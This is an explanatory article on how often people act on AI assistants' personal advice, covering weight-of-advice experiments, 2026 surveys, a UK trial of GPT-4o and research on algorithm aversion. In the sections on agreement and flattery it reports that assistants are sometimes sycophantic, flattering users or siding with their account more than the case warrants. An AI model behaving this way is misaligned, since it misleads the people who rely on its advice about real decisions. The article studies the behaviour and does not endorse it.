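# How much people follow AI advice about their personal lives

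## What counts as following advice, and how it is measured

Advice-taking means using another party's recommendation to form a judgment or make a decision. Psychologists have studied it in laboratories since at least the 1990s, mostly with human advisers and questions that have numerical answers. People now also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT what to do about their health, work, money and relationships. It is uncertain how often they act on the reply, and more uncertain whether they would have acted differently without it. Assistants also sometimes side with the person asking, and the standard measure of advice-taking does not work when the adviser and the person being advised agree.

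Suppose Ruth learns that a close friend has repeated something she said in confidence. She asks an AI assistant whether to confront the friend, and it says she should. To measure whether Ruth followed the advice, a researcher could record a changed opinion if she rated the case for confronting the friend at 55 out of 100 before asking and 70 afterwards. The researcher could record a stated intention if Ruth says she will raise the matter on Saturday, or a reported action if she says in a questionnaire three weeks later that she had the conversation. The researcher could record an observed choice if someone saw the message Ruth sent, or if an experimenter recorded which of two options she took in a laboratory.

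These outcomes often differ. Ruth may be persuaded but lose her nerve on Saturday. Her report three weeks later depends on her memory and on what she counts as a confrontation, which might include a pointed joke over coffee. Observation avoids both problems, but researchers can rarely watch people deal with their friends, so the choices they do observe tend to be smaller and more artificial than the ones people bring to an assistant.

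Reported action gives the follow rate, the percentage of people who later say they did what the adviser suggested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured one in its trial of advice from real conversations. A follow rate doesn't show how much the advice changed what people did. Suppose 60 of 100 people in Ruth's position would have confronted the friend anyway, and 70 do so after an assistant tells all 100 to. The follow rate is 70%, but the advice changed the conduct of only about ten people. If an assistant instead tells each person to do what they were already inclined to do, and they all do it, the follow rate is 100% even though the advice may have changed nothing. The follow rate therefore overstates the influence of an assistant that agrees with its users, and only a comparison with similar people who got different advice, or none, can correct for that.

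### How many people ask

The newest figure for adults comes from a British poll that the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released in October 2026. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 21% of the 2,000 adults polled use chatbots for personal guidance, as do 42% of Generation Z adults. Of those who ask for such advice, 54% called it more helpful than their family and friends. The 54% figure measures satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with advice they then ignore.

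American surveys get different answers because they ask different questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that about half use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support. One in five use them for medical advice, according to Good Morning America's account of the same survey. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, found a higher share, with 32% of adults having turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. "Information" is a broader category than "advice" and includes people who only wanted to look up a symptom.

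Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) is the survey that comes closest to Ruth's question. It found in May 2026 that 27% of American adults online had used an AI model for some social, emotional or personal purpose, including amusement, in the past six months. Of that group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, which is about 14% of adults online.

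Usage records count conversations, and personal advice makes up a much smaller share of those. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier on roughly 639,000 conversations that different users had with the company's assistant, Claude, in March and April 2026. About 6% sought personal guidance, which the study limited to people asking what they themselves should do, so a general question about friendship would not count. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Questions like Ruth's therefore account for less than 1% of all conversations with Claude, though that is still a great many questions because so many people use it. As the researchers acknowledged, transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or how people acted afterwards, so measuring those effects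 requires an experiment.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of what psychologists know about how much advice sways people comes from the judge-advisor experiment, a design that goes back to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. A participant, the "judge", answers a question alone, usually with a number, such as the distance between two cities or the rent of a flat. The experimenter then shows the judge an adviser's answer to the same question, and the judge gives a second answer, which may be the same as the first. Some experimenters pay for accuracy. The adviser may be an expert, another participant, the average of a crowd or an algorithm, and need not give reasons for the answer.

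The first answer is the important part of the design. Without it, an experimenter who saw a judge end up near the advice could not tell whether the advice had moved the judge or the two had agreed all along. With it, the experimenter can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge first estimates a flat's monthly rent at £900, the adviser says £1,200, and the judge settles on £1,020. The judge moved £120 out of a possible £300, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A judge who stuck to £900 would score 0, one who adopted £1,200 would score 1, and one who split the difference at £1,050 would score 0.5. A judge who moved away from the advice, to £870, would score −0.1, but researchers usually record negative scores as 0. Such cases are uncommon with numerical questions, but recording them as 0 hides people who react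 against advice and slightly raises the average.

The usual benchmark for good judgment is giving the advice and one's own estimate equal weight, because this minimizes error variance when judge and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If each has an error variance of v, a judge who gives the advice a weight of w ends up with an error variance of ((1 − w)² + w²)v. This is smallest at w = 0.5, where it is half of v. Weights near 0.5 do almost as well, so the judge in the example, with a weight of 0.4, still gets down to 0.52v, whereas ignoring the advice would leave the full v. The best weight is higher when the adviser is more accurate than the judge. For example, if the adviser's error variance is half the judge's, the judge should move two-thirds of the way toward the advice.

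People generally stop short of the benchmark. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Each effect size was the average weight of advice under one set of conditions. On average, participants moved 39% of the way to the advice. What they had heard about the adviser made the clearest difference. They moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high-quality advice.

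People tend to give their own first opinion more weight than an equally good opinion from someone else, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Some discounting probably remains even at 48%, because the right weight for an adviser who is better than the judge is above one half. The gap between 32% and 37% is small. It barely reached statistical significance in the model that combined several predictors, and Bailey and colleagues treat the two figures as equal in their discussion.

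Results also varied widely around these averages, almost entirely because of real differences between studies and between conditions within them, rather than sampling error. The variances that Bailey and colleagues report imply that the average weight in a new experiment could plausibly fall anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.7. Some studies with low weights appear to have gone unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the estimates for low, neutral and high quality to 29%, 36% and 41%.

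When participants knew nothing specific about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. Whether Ruth should confront her friend has no definite answer, so this result suggests she would be fairly open to influence. But the uncertain questions in the pooled studies were about things like coffee sales and patients' ratings of physicians, where participants had little at stake and no history with anyone involved. The meta-analysis also left out choices between different courses of action, such as Ruth's. In 111 of the 129 datasets, participants received the advice through a computer, mostly from someone anonymous, and the main literature search dates from February 2020, before conversational assistants were in general use. The 39% figure is a reasonable starting point for thinking about advice, but it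 is not an estimate for AI assistants.

Researchers are less sure why people discount advice than that they do. One explanation is that judges know their own reasons but not the adviser's. A judge remembers why £900 seemed right, but sees only the adviser's figure of £1,200. This fits the finding that people take more advice when they say they know little about the subject or when the question is hard, because they then have fewer reasons of their own to weigh against it. However, people who know little are also less confident, which might explain the same result. Another explanation is risk. An unfamiliar adviser might be bad, and people give more weight to the possible harm from bad advice than to the possible gain from good advice, so they treat an unknown adviser much as they would a poor one. The closeness of the 32% and 37% figures fits this explanation. Other researchers argue that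 people want a decision to be their own and like to think well of their own judgment. If that were a strong motive, one might expect people in individualist cultures to discount advice more, but Bailey and colleagues found no such pattern. They also found no difference by age or gender, although very few participants were under 18 or over 65.

If people discount advice mainly because they aren't given the reasons for it, they should discount an AI assistant's advice less than the advice in these experiments, since an assistant supplies paragraphs of argument with its recommendation. If they discount it mainly because they want the decision to be their own, more argument may not reduce the discounting much. The pooled studies cannot show which cause matters more, because so few of them let judge and adviser talk.

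### When the adviser agrees

In a typical judge-advisor experiment, the adviser's number does not depend on what the judge has just said. An AI assistant, however, has usually heard the user's side of the story before it replies, and its reply may favor that side. Sycophancy is agreeing with or affirming the user more than the case warrants, and "agreeable assistant" here means one that does this. For example, if Ruth's friend plainly broke a confidence, an assistant is right to call that a breach of trust, but it is being sycophantic if it calls the friend malicious after hearing only Ruth's account.

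Whether a given conversation is sycophantic is a matter of judgment, so researchers have to choose a test. Anthropic used an automatic grader that checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised the user's ideas only as much as they merited, and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they didn't. The grader was itself a Claude model and will have made mistakes. The figures also describe the models of early 2026, and Anthropic halved the rate for relationship guidance between Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7. In Elon University's survey, 35% of the people who use AI for social or personal purposes said it agrees with them too much at times.

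The weight of advice cannot measure how an assistant affects people when it agrees with them. Suppose Ruth starts at 70 out of 100 in favour of confronting her friend, and the assistant's reply also amounts to 70. The denominator, which is the advice minus her first answer, is then zero. If Ruth stays at 70, her weight of advice is 0/0. If the agreement emboldens her and she goes up to 85, it is 15/0. Both are undefined, so the analyst has to drop her from the data, even though the conversation plainly affected her in the second case.

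The formula also works poorly when the assistant nearly agrees with the user. If the assistant's reply had amounted to 72, Ruth's move from 70 to 85 would give a weight of 7.5, on a scale that is supposed to end at 1. When the assistant goes further than the user, the formula gives a plausible figure that is easy to misread. If the reply amounts to 90 and Ruth moves from 70 to 80, her weight of advice is 0.5, the same as that of a judge who sensibly moved halfway toward a well-informed critic's position. The formula measures how far people move toward the adviser's position, but not whether the adviser started from theirs.

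Researchers who study agreement therefore need other measures. The most direct is certainty, because Ruth may become surer of her answer without changing it. Extremity is the distance of an answer from the midpoint of the scale, so if Ruth moves from 62 to 81, her distance grows from 12 points to 31. Intention is how likely she says she is to speak to the friend, or to apologise for her part in the quarrel. Researchers have to take each measure both before and after the advice, or randomly assign people to different assistants, because people differ a good deal in how sure they are to begin with.

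Convergence is a narrowing of the gap between two groups' average views. Suppose people who lean toward confronting a friend average 70, and people who lean against it average 30. After a talk with an even-handed assistant, the averages might be 62 and 38, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 24. After a talk with an agreeable assistant, they might be 74 and 26, which widens the gap to 48 and is called divergence. Experimenters have applied this measure to agreeable assistants. It does not require anyone to know the right answer to a personal dilemma, and it can reveal a loss that measures of individual change miss. If nobody moves after talking to the agreeable assistant, the averages stay at 70 and 30 and there seems to be no effect, but the even-handed assistant would have brought the groups 16 points closer together.

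That example, like every estimate of an agreeable assistant's influence, depends on what the assistant is compared with. Some experiments compare it with a neutral assistant, which neither supports nor opposes the person. Others use an assistant that disagrees, or no assistant at all. Suppose that people in Ruth's position finish at 75 after agreement, 65 after a neutral conversation and 50 after disagreement. The effect of agreement is then 10 points compared with the neutral conversation and 25 compared with disagreement, but the larger figure includes any drop caused by disagreement.

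Experiments also use different scales, so differences in points are hard to compare. Researchers usually deal with this by reporting a standardised effect, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. If certainty averages 74 with an agreeable assistant and 66 with a neutral one, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, then d is 8/20, or 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random person from the agreeable group has about a 61% chance of being more certain than a random person from the neutral group. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

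Because d divides the difference between groups by the spread of scores, a large d can come from a homogeneous sample as well as from a powerful treatment. The same 8 points would give a d of 0.8 in a sample of very similar people whose scores had a standard deviation of 10. A d for opinion also doesn't measure how much conduct changed. If people confronted a friend whenever their certainty passed a fixed point, and half of the neutral group passed it, a d of 0.4 would raise the share who act from 50% to about 66%. That calculation assumes that everyone who becomes certain enough acts, but some may lose their nerve, as Ruth did on Saturday, so 66% is better treated as an upper limit.

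## How often people act on an assistant's advice after a real conversation

The most direct evidence comes from a UK AI Security Institute trial, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and reported two to three weeks later whether they had followed its advice. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% of those who had only talked about a hobby. The second figure makes the first much harder to interpret.

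### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited participants in July 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample broadly matched the UK census. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions meant to bring out a problem worth discussing. One of the relationship questions was "Have you ever felt betrayed by others?"

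The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions. In eight of them, participants discussed their problem with GPT-4o, whose instructions varied in three ways. The instructions either set out professional best practice in detail or only briefly covered safety, either required specific, actionable advice or left the type of advice open, and either included the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers or did not. In the ninth condition, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest, and GPT-4o was instructed only to stay on the topic.

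Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution. A second model checked each reply before the participant saw it, and if it flagged the reply as harmful, GPT-4o had to write a new one. When the researchers later reviewed the flagged replies, they found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of all replies. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply. The trial therefore measured how people respond to mostly sensible advice, not whether they would follow bad advice as readily.

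Of the 2,302 participants, 2,190 (95%) returned for the follow-up and gave usable answers. A higher pay rate for the second session helped retention, and the dropouts were not concentrated in any one condition. Dropouts cannot have distorted the result much, because the follow rate would still be about 72% even if all of them had ignored the advice.

At the follow-up, participants reported whether they had followed the advice, and the researchers recorded this as yes or no. They also asked "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" and repeated questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and general well-being. Nobody checked whether participants had actually done what they reported.

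### What participants reported

The gap between the advice conditions and the hobby condition was 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval (the range of values most plausible given the data) of 10 to 22 points. Of the three instructions, only the one about personal information clearly made a difference. When GPT-4o had the participant's details, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. The interval for that difference is 0.2 to 8 points, so the effect may be very small. Telling GPT-4o to be specific and actionable did not reliably raise the follow rate, which is surprising because vague advice seems harder to act on.

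Participants reported following the advice in 73.0% of conversations about health, 70.5% of those about relationships and 64.8% of those about careers. Only the difference between health and careers was statistically significant. One possible reason is that a person can go to bed earlier without anyone's permission, while a promotion or a new job depends on an employer and takes longer than three weeks.

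All three rates are below the headline figure of 75.6%, and Luettgau and colleagues do not explain why. The two calculations probably have different denominators. For example, the headline figure may leave out people who said they had received no advice, while the topic rates include them. The topic rates cover 1,698 of the roughly 1,950 people from the advice conditions who returned for the follow-up, so about 250 had discussed something else, such as money or sleep. These people cannot account for the gap, because if the three main topics were about equally common, the overall rate would reach only 73% even if all 250 had followed their advice. It is safer to say that 70 to 75% of participants reported following the advice than to quote 75.6%.

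In the trial, people followed advice most often for problems of intermediate severity and less often for milder or more severe ones, based on a combination of each participant's own severity rating and an AI grader's. The follow rate was lowest, at 62%, for problems that participants themselves rated as very severe, which gives some support to the idea that people are more careful with serious problems. People with trivial problems may not have bothered to act, and people with very severe ones may have turned to someone else or found the advice too slight to help, but the trial did not test either explanation.

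The stakes of the advice, as distinct from the severity of the problem, had no clear relationship with whether people followed it. An AI grader scored the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Participants reported following more than 60% of the advice at the high end. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not rely on AI less when more depends on the outcome, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The estimated effect of higher stakes was slightly negative, and its interval includes a modest decline. The highest of the five bands of stakes also seems to have contained only seven people, so the trial provides almost no evidence about advice to end a marriage or sell a house.

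The best predictor of whether participants later reported following the advice was how strongly they intended to, which they rated straight after the conversation. Each extra point on that scale went with nearly double the odds of following it. Participants were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. Religious believers reported following advice more often than non-believers, at roughly 79% against 70% for people who were otherwise average. Younger people and more frequent chatbot users also followed advice more often, but only by one or two percentage points for each step on the age or usage scale. These are all correlations. Religious participants, for example, might trust advice more, or might bring up problems that are easier to advise on.

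The advice did not make participants happier than a chat about hobbies did. Those who discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being right after the conversation than those who discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Participants who said they had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but the difference was the same size in the hobby group. In every condition, about 6 to 8% of people had symptoms of depression or anxiety that worsened past a clinical threshold.

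### How much of the action the advice caused

The 16-point gap between the hobby group and the other participants is the difference between follow rates for two kinds of advice. It doesn't show that advice changed the behaviour of 16 people in every 100, because the study had no group of people with personal problems who received no advice. Every participant talked to a chatbot, and the hobby group got advice too, but not about personal problems. GPT-4o made suggestions in roughly 40% of its replies to them, compared with about 90% in the other conditions. A participant who talked about board games and then tried one that GPT-4o had recommended could truthfully say they had followed its advice.

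Measuring the effect of the advice would have required a group of people with the same problems who got no advice. Many of them would probably have done the same things anyway. Someone who picks sleep as a topic and discusses it for 20 minutes is likely to be ready to do something about it, and may already have thought of the standard suggestions, such as drinking less coffee and keeping a regular bedtime. The hobby group can't show how many people would have acted without advice, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than 16 points.

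The yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish a participant who did everything GPT-4o suggested from one who did a single thing out of ten. If a participant receives ten suggestions and has a 13% chance of acting on each, independently of the others, the chance of acting on at least one is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. With four suggestions, it falls to 43%. A large gap between the groups could therefore appear because one group got more advice, even if people in both ignored most of it.

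The amount of advice is probably not the whole explanation, though. GPT-4o gave advice in a larger share of its replies to participants who reported following it, but the difference was only about five percentage points. Giving GPT-4o personal information raised the follow rate without increasing the number of suggestions.

Self-reporting probably inflates both rates. The researchers who asked whether participants had followed the advice were also paying them, and some participants may have said yes to be helpful. Others may have stretched the definition, as Ruth would if she counted a pointed joke as a confrontation. It is hard to know how common this was, but a rate of almost 60% after a chat about hobbies suggests that participants said yes readily. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that people who tend to say they followed advice may also tend to say they feel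 better, which would explain why the benefit of following advice looked the same in both groups.

Two results suggest that the advice had some effect. First, surprising advice had a higher follow rate. People are unlikely to have already been planning to do something that surprised them, so if the follow rate consisted mostly of people carrying out existing plans, it should have been lower for surprising advice. Second, about four more people in every 100 reported following advice from an assistant that had more personal information about them. This is the best causal evidence in the trial, because the researchers randomly assigned which people got that assistant, and both groups discussed the same kinds of problem. However, an assistant that knows more about a person may simply be better at guessing what they were going to do anyway.

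The trial is good evidence that most people do something in line with an assistant's advice after one short conversation, on serious problems as well as trivial ones. It is weak evidence about how many of them did so because of the advice. GPT-4o was more than a year old when the trial took place, and later models may have more or less influence.

### Flattery and the follow rate

The researchers also had an AI grader score each of GPT-4o's replies for sycophancy under five headings: excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, putting the user's preferences ahead of accuracy, and validation seeking. Validation seeking here means the chatbot trying to win the user's approval, not the user wanting reassurance.

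Overall sycophancy had no clear relationship with whether participants followed the advice. When the researchers later looked at the five headings separately, flattery and validation seeking predicted following it. Each extra point for flattery, on a scale from 0 to 3, went with about 50% higher odds of following the advice, and each extra point for validation seeking with about 60%. Both estimates are imprecise. For flattery, the data are compatible with anything from 9% higher odds to more than double the odds.

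There are good reasons to be cautious about these two results. The researchers had not planned the analysis, and testing five headings instead of one made an accidental link more likely. They also did not randomly assign people to a flattering assistant. GPT-4o may have praised participants who arrived with a sensible plan and a lot of enthusiasm, and those participants would have been more likely to act regardless of what it said.

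The absence of an overall link between sycophancy and following advice is also inconclusive. GPT-4o was not instructed to be sycophantic in any of the eight conditions, so the conversations may not have varied enough in sycophancy to show an effect. The follow rate also includes people who did what they already wanted to do, so even a strong link would not have shown that GPT-4o's agreement had persuaded anyone.

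### What people say in surveys

Several surveys in 2026 asked Americans whether they had acted on what an AI told them, mostly about health. The share who said they had ranges from 14% to 81%, largely because the surveys defined acting differently.

The highest figure comes from *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*, an EMARKETER trade report in which 81% of people who asked an AI about their health took some relevant action afterwards. The most common action, at 42%, was looking for more information to check the answer, and 40% consulted a healthcare provider. People can do either without following the advice, and some of them clearly doubted it. Fewer people took actions that come closer to following it, with 32% trying a new health behaviour the AI had suggested and 18% adjusting medication, which is worrying if no doctor was involved.

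A better question asks people to compare what they did with what they would have done. One such question, in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, asks whether there was a time when respondents did not see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of information or advice from AI. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, estimate from the same research programme that about 14 million American adults, or around 5%, have skipped a visit after using AI. FOX 5 New York's *AI shaping our health care decisions* puts the share at 14% of the people polled, but 14% of all adults would be more than 35 million, so the percentage must describe a smaller group, presumably people who use AI for health questions. Raynes and Maese also report that only 4% of those who use AI for health information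 strongly trust its accuracy, so some people apparently skip visits because of information they do not strongly trust.

Insurance seller eHealth got a much higher figure. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026), 37% of people who used AI for health said the advice had led them not to get care, 30% said it had led them to get care, 6% said it had changed the care they were already getting, and 27% said it had changed nothing. If these answers are accurate, AI advice altered the decisions of nearly three-quarters of these users, though its effects on whether they got care partly cancel out. A survey limited to skipped visits would miss the people whom an assistant persuaded to see a doctor.

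Unlike the UK trial's question, these questions are about cause, but respondents have to work out the cause themselves. A man who decided against seeing a doctor about his knee may credit the chatbot for that decision when his knee was getting better anyway. He may also not notice that the chatbot's calm tone had persuaded him before he thought about it.

There is less evidence about money. *Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers* (Almazora, 2026) describes a study by Evergreen.ai, which makes an AI financial advice app. Investors who already paid for financial advice were the most likely to act on a chatbot's answers without checking them. One would expect the opposite if people turned to chatbots mainly because they had no one else to ask. But the company has a commercial interest in the subject, and people who pay for advice may have more financial decisions to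 make.

### From intention to action

Experiments with AI assistants often report what people intend to do rather than what they did. In a three-week study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that people who talked to an affirming assistant reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people who talked to a neutral or a challenging one. What such results mean for behaviour depends on how much behaviour changes when intentions do.

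The standard estimate of how much changing people's intentions changes their behaviour comes from *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006). This meta-analysis covers 47 experimental tests in which an intervention changed what people intended to do and researchers then measured what they did. On average, the interventions had a medium-to-large standardised effect on intentions (0.66) and a small-to-medium effect on behaviour (0.36), a little over half as large. Intentions had less effect on behaviour when people had little control over it or when habits could drive it.

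Research on exercise has found a similar pattern. Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention–behaviour gap?*, pooled ten studies with 3,899 participants and found that 46% of the people who intended to be active did not follow through. Feil, Fritsch and Rhodes (2023) repeated the analysis with much more data in *The intention-behaviour gap in physical activity* and again found that just under half did not. Hardly anyone became active without intending to.

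The UK trial's follow rate looks very high next to these results. About 54% of people who intended to exercise did so, whereas 70 to 75% of all the trial's participants, including those who had not intended to follow GPT-4o's advice, reported following it. Different standards are a more likely explanation than unusually effective advice. The exercise studies generally asked whether people had reached a set level of activity, while the trial's participants could choose which of many suggestions to count and could count a small step as following one.

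Behaviour can also change when stated intentions do not. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of a chatbot that coached people to be more active, participants' self-reported step counts rose by an average of about 67 for each day after enrolment, while their stated intention to follow the chatbot's advice did not change significantly. This is weak evidence at most, because time since enrolment explained only 5% of the variation in steps and intentions may have been high from the start.

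Webb and Sheeran's ratio can convert effects on intention into rough estimates of effects on behaviour. Suppose an agreeable assistant raises people's intention to confront a friend by 0.4 standard deviations compared with a neutral one. Multiplying by 0.36/0.66 gives an effect on behaviour of about 0.22. If half of the people who talked to the neutral assistant would have confronted the friend, about 59% of those who talked to the agreeable one would do so. If the effect on behaviour were as large as the effect on intention, the figure would be 66%.

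The conversion is only approximate. Many of the experiments behind it dealt with health behaviour that people have to keep up for weeks, such as exercise, while Ruth has to speak to her friend only once. That should make her intention easier to act on, especially if she can send a text message a minute after the assistant has told her she is right. But confronting a friend is more unpleasant than going for a walk, and she has until Saturday to change her mind.

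## Whether people discount advice because it comes from a machine

Everyone in the UK trial knew that the adviser was a machine, and most still reported following its advice. The trial had no human advisers, so it cannot show whether people would have followed the same advice more readily from a person. Two well-known studies have compatible results, although they seem to disagree. One found algorithm aversion, meaning that people relied less on advice because it came from a machine, while the other found algorithm appreciation, meaning that they relied on it more for that reason. Neither study involved a conversation or a decision about the participant's own life.

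### Losing faith in a model after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants played business school admissions officers who read real applicants' test scores, interview ratings and other details, then forecast how well each applicant had gone on to do compared with classmates. In the other two, participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model did both tasks using the same information. The participants' forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's for students and 90 to 97% more for airline passengers.

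In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts next to the true outcomes, one made their own forecasts and learned how far off they were, one did both, and one did neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was an earlier participant.

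Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Judging by the test statistics, watching both the model and the human make forecasts cut the share who bet on the model by roughly 40 percentage points in the first student study and by about 15 points in the airline studies. The share fell even though 83% of the people who watched both had seen the model beat the human.

People may have turned away from the model because seeing its errors lowered their confidence in it. In the first study, people who had not seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 for people who had. Seeing the human forecasts, which had larger errors, reliably lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies. People who had seen the model err were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most still bet on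 the human.

Part of the fall in confidence was reasonable, because people had expected far too much. In the larger airline study, participants with no experience of the task guessed that the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Those who had watched it guessed about 15. Their mistake was to respond by choosing a worse forecaster. Wanting perfect forecasts doesn't fully explain this choice. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

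Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing errors reduces people's trust in a machine more than their trust in a person. Other researchers have often cited the paper as evidence that people distrust machines in general, but it did not show this.

### Giving more weight to an algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the judge-advisor design. In the main experiments, every participant received the same number as advice, and only the description of its source differed. The number was the average of many earlier participants' estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that averaged their estimates. Nobody learned how accurate the advice was before giving a final answer.

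The task closest to personal life was about romantic attraction. The 286 participants read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike and saw a photograph of a possible date. They predicted, on scales from 1 to 100, how attractive and how funny Julia or Mike would find this person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. One group read that the advice came from 48 people in another study, and the other group read that it came from an algorithm. The average weight of advice was 0.26 when the advice was attributed to people and 0.38 when it was attributed to the algorithm, a standardised difference of 0.44.

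The label had a similar effect in the other experiments of this kind:

| Task in Logg and colleagues | Participants | Weight of human advice | Weight of algorithmic advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A stranger's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's position in next week's chart | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A stranger's weight, with an individual as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

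This surprised specialists. The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the 48 people, but only about as much as people usually give an adviser. Its weight of 0.38 is almost exactly the 39% average that Bailey and colleagues found across the advice literature. Participants treated the 48 people like a poor adviser. They discounted both sources too much, because an average of 48 opinions is usually much more accurate than one person's guess.

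A further experiment with 671 people compared advice from one person with advice that an algorithm produced from the estimates of 314 people. Participants moved their own estimates 24% of the way toward the person's advice and 34% of the way toward the algorithm's. They should have moved about halfway toward the person's and nearly all the way toward the algorithm's. People can therefore give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's ("algorithm appreciation") and still give it much less than they should.

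The attraction task also differs from Ruth's problem. Participants guessed how one stranger would feel about another, and had no stake in the evening going well. Ruth is deciding whether to confront a friend she knows much better than any adviser does, and she has to live with the result. The experiment shows that people will let an algorithm influence a judgment about feelings, but it doesn't show whether they would follow its advice about their own friendships.

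### Why the two findings differ

The most important difference is whether people saw the machine make mistakes. Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback. In the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to the human or were about evenly split, which fits the later results. People tend to trust a machine's judgment at least as much as a person's before they see errors, but afterwards they tend to lose more confidence in a machine than in a person.

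People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgment is the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without feedback and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Much of the apparent distrust of machines is therefore egocentric discounting, a tendency to favor one's own opinion that also applies to advice from humans. The judge-advisor comparison avoids this problem because participants in both groups weigh the advice against their own opinion.

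Another difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose a forecaster, while most later experiments let them revise an estimate. Having to choose can exaggerate a slight preference. Someone who trusts their own forecasts a little more than the model's will give the model no weight if they must pick one, but might move 40% of the way toward it if they can combine the two. But having to choose doesn't by itself produce aversion to algorithms. When Logg and colleagues let 52 students pick between advice from an algorithm and advice from another student, 39 picked the algorithm.

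Errors are probably harder to see in personal advice than in any of these experiments. The business-school participants saw the right answer after each of 15 practice forecasts, but Ruth will never find out what the right answer was. If she confronts her friend and they stop speaking, she cannot know whether the friendship would have ended anyway, only more slowly, if she had said nothing. She might notice a factual mistake, such as the assistant confusing two people in her story, which could lower her trust in the rest of its reply. But bad advice with no obvious mistake would be hard for her to recognise, even afterwards.

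### Whether to respond, and how far to move

An average weight of advice of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way towards the advice, or that half the people ignored it and the other half moved 80% of the way. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) argues that people take advice in two steps. They first decide whether to respond at all (activation), and then how far to move (integration).

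Their four main experiments asked American adults to identify a painting's period, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and whether someone with given characteristics earned at least $50,000 a year. Participants answered on a slider between two options, so each answer also recorded how sure they were. They then saw advice next to a picture of either a person or a computer, and answered again. The advice followed the same rules in both groups, and the researchers told everyone it was 80% accurate. The researchers counted participants as responding to the advice if they moved the slider by more than the width of its knob.

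Participants responded to advice from the AI more often than to advice from people in the tasks about paintings (52% to 46%), cities (55% to 48%) and incomes (48% to 42%). In the sarcasm task, they responded to people more often (40% to 34%). Those who responded to the AI and those who responded to people did not differ significantly in how far they moved their answers. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), which uses the same two-step model, also found that people changed their answers about half the time.

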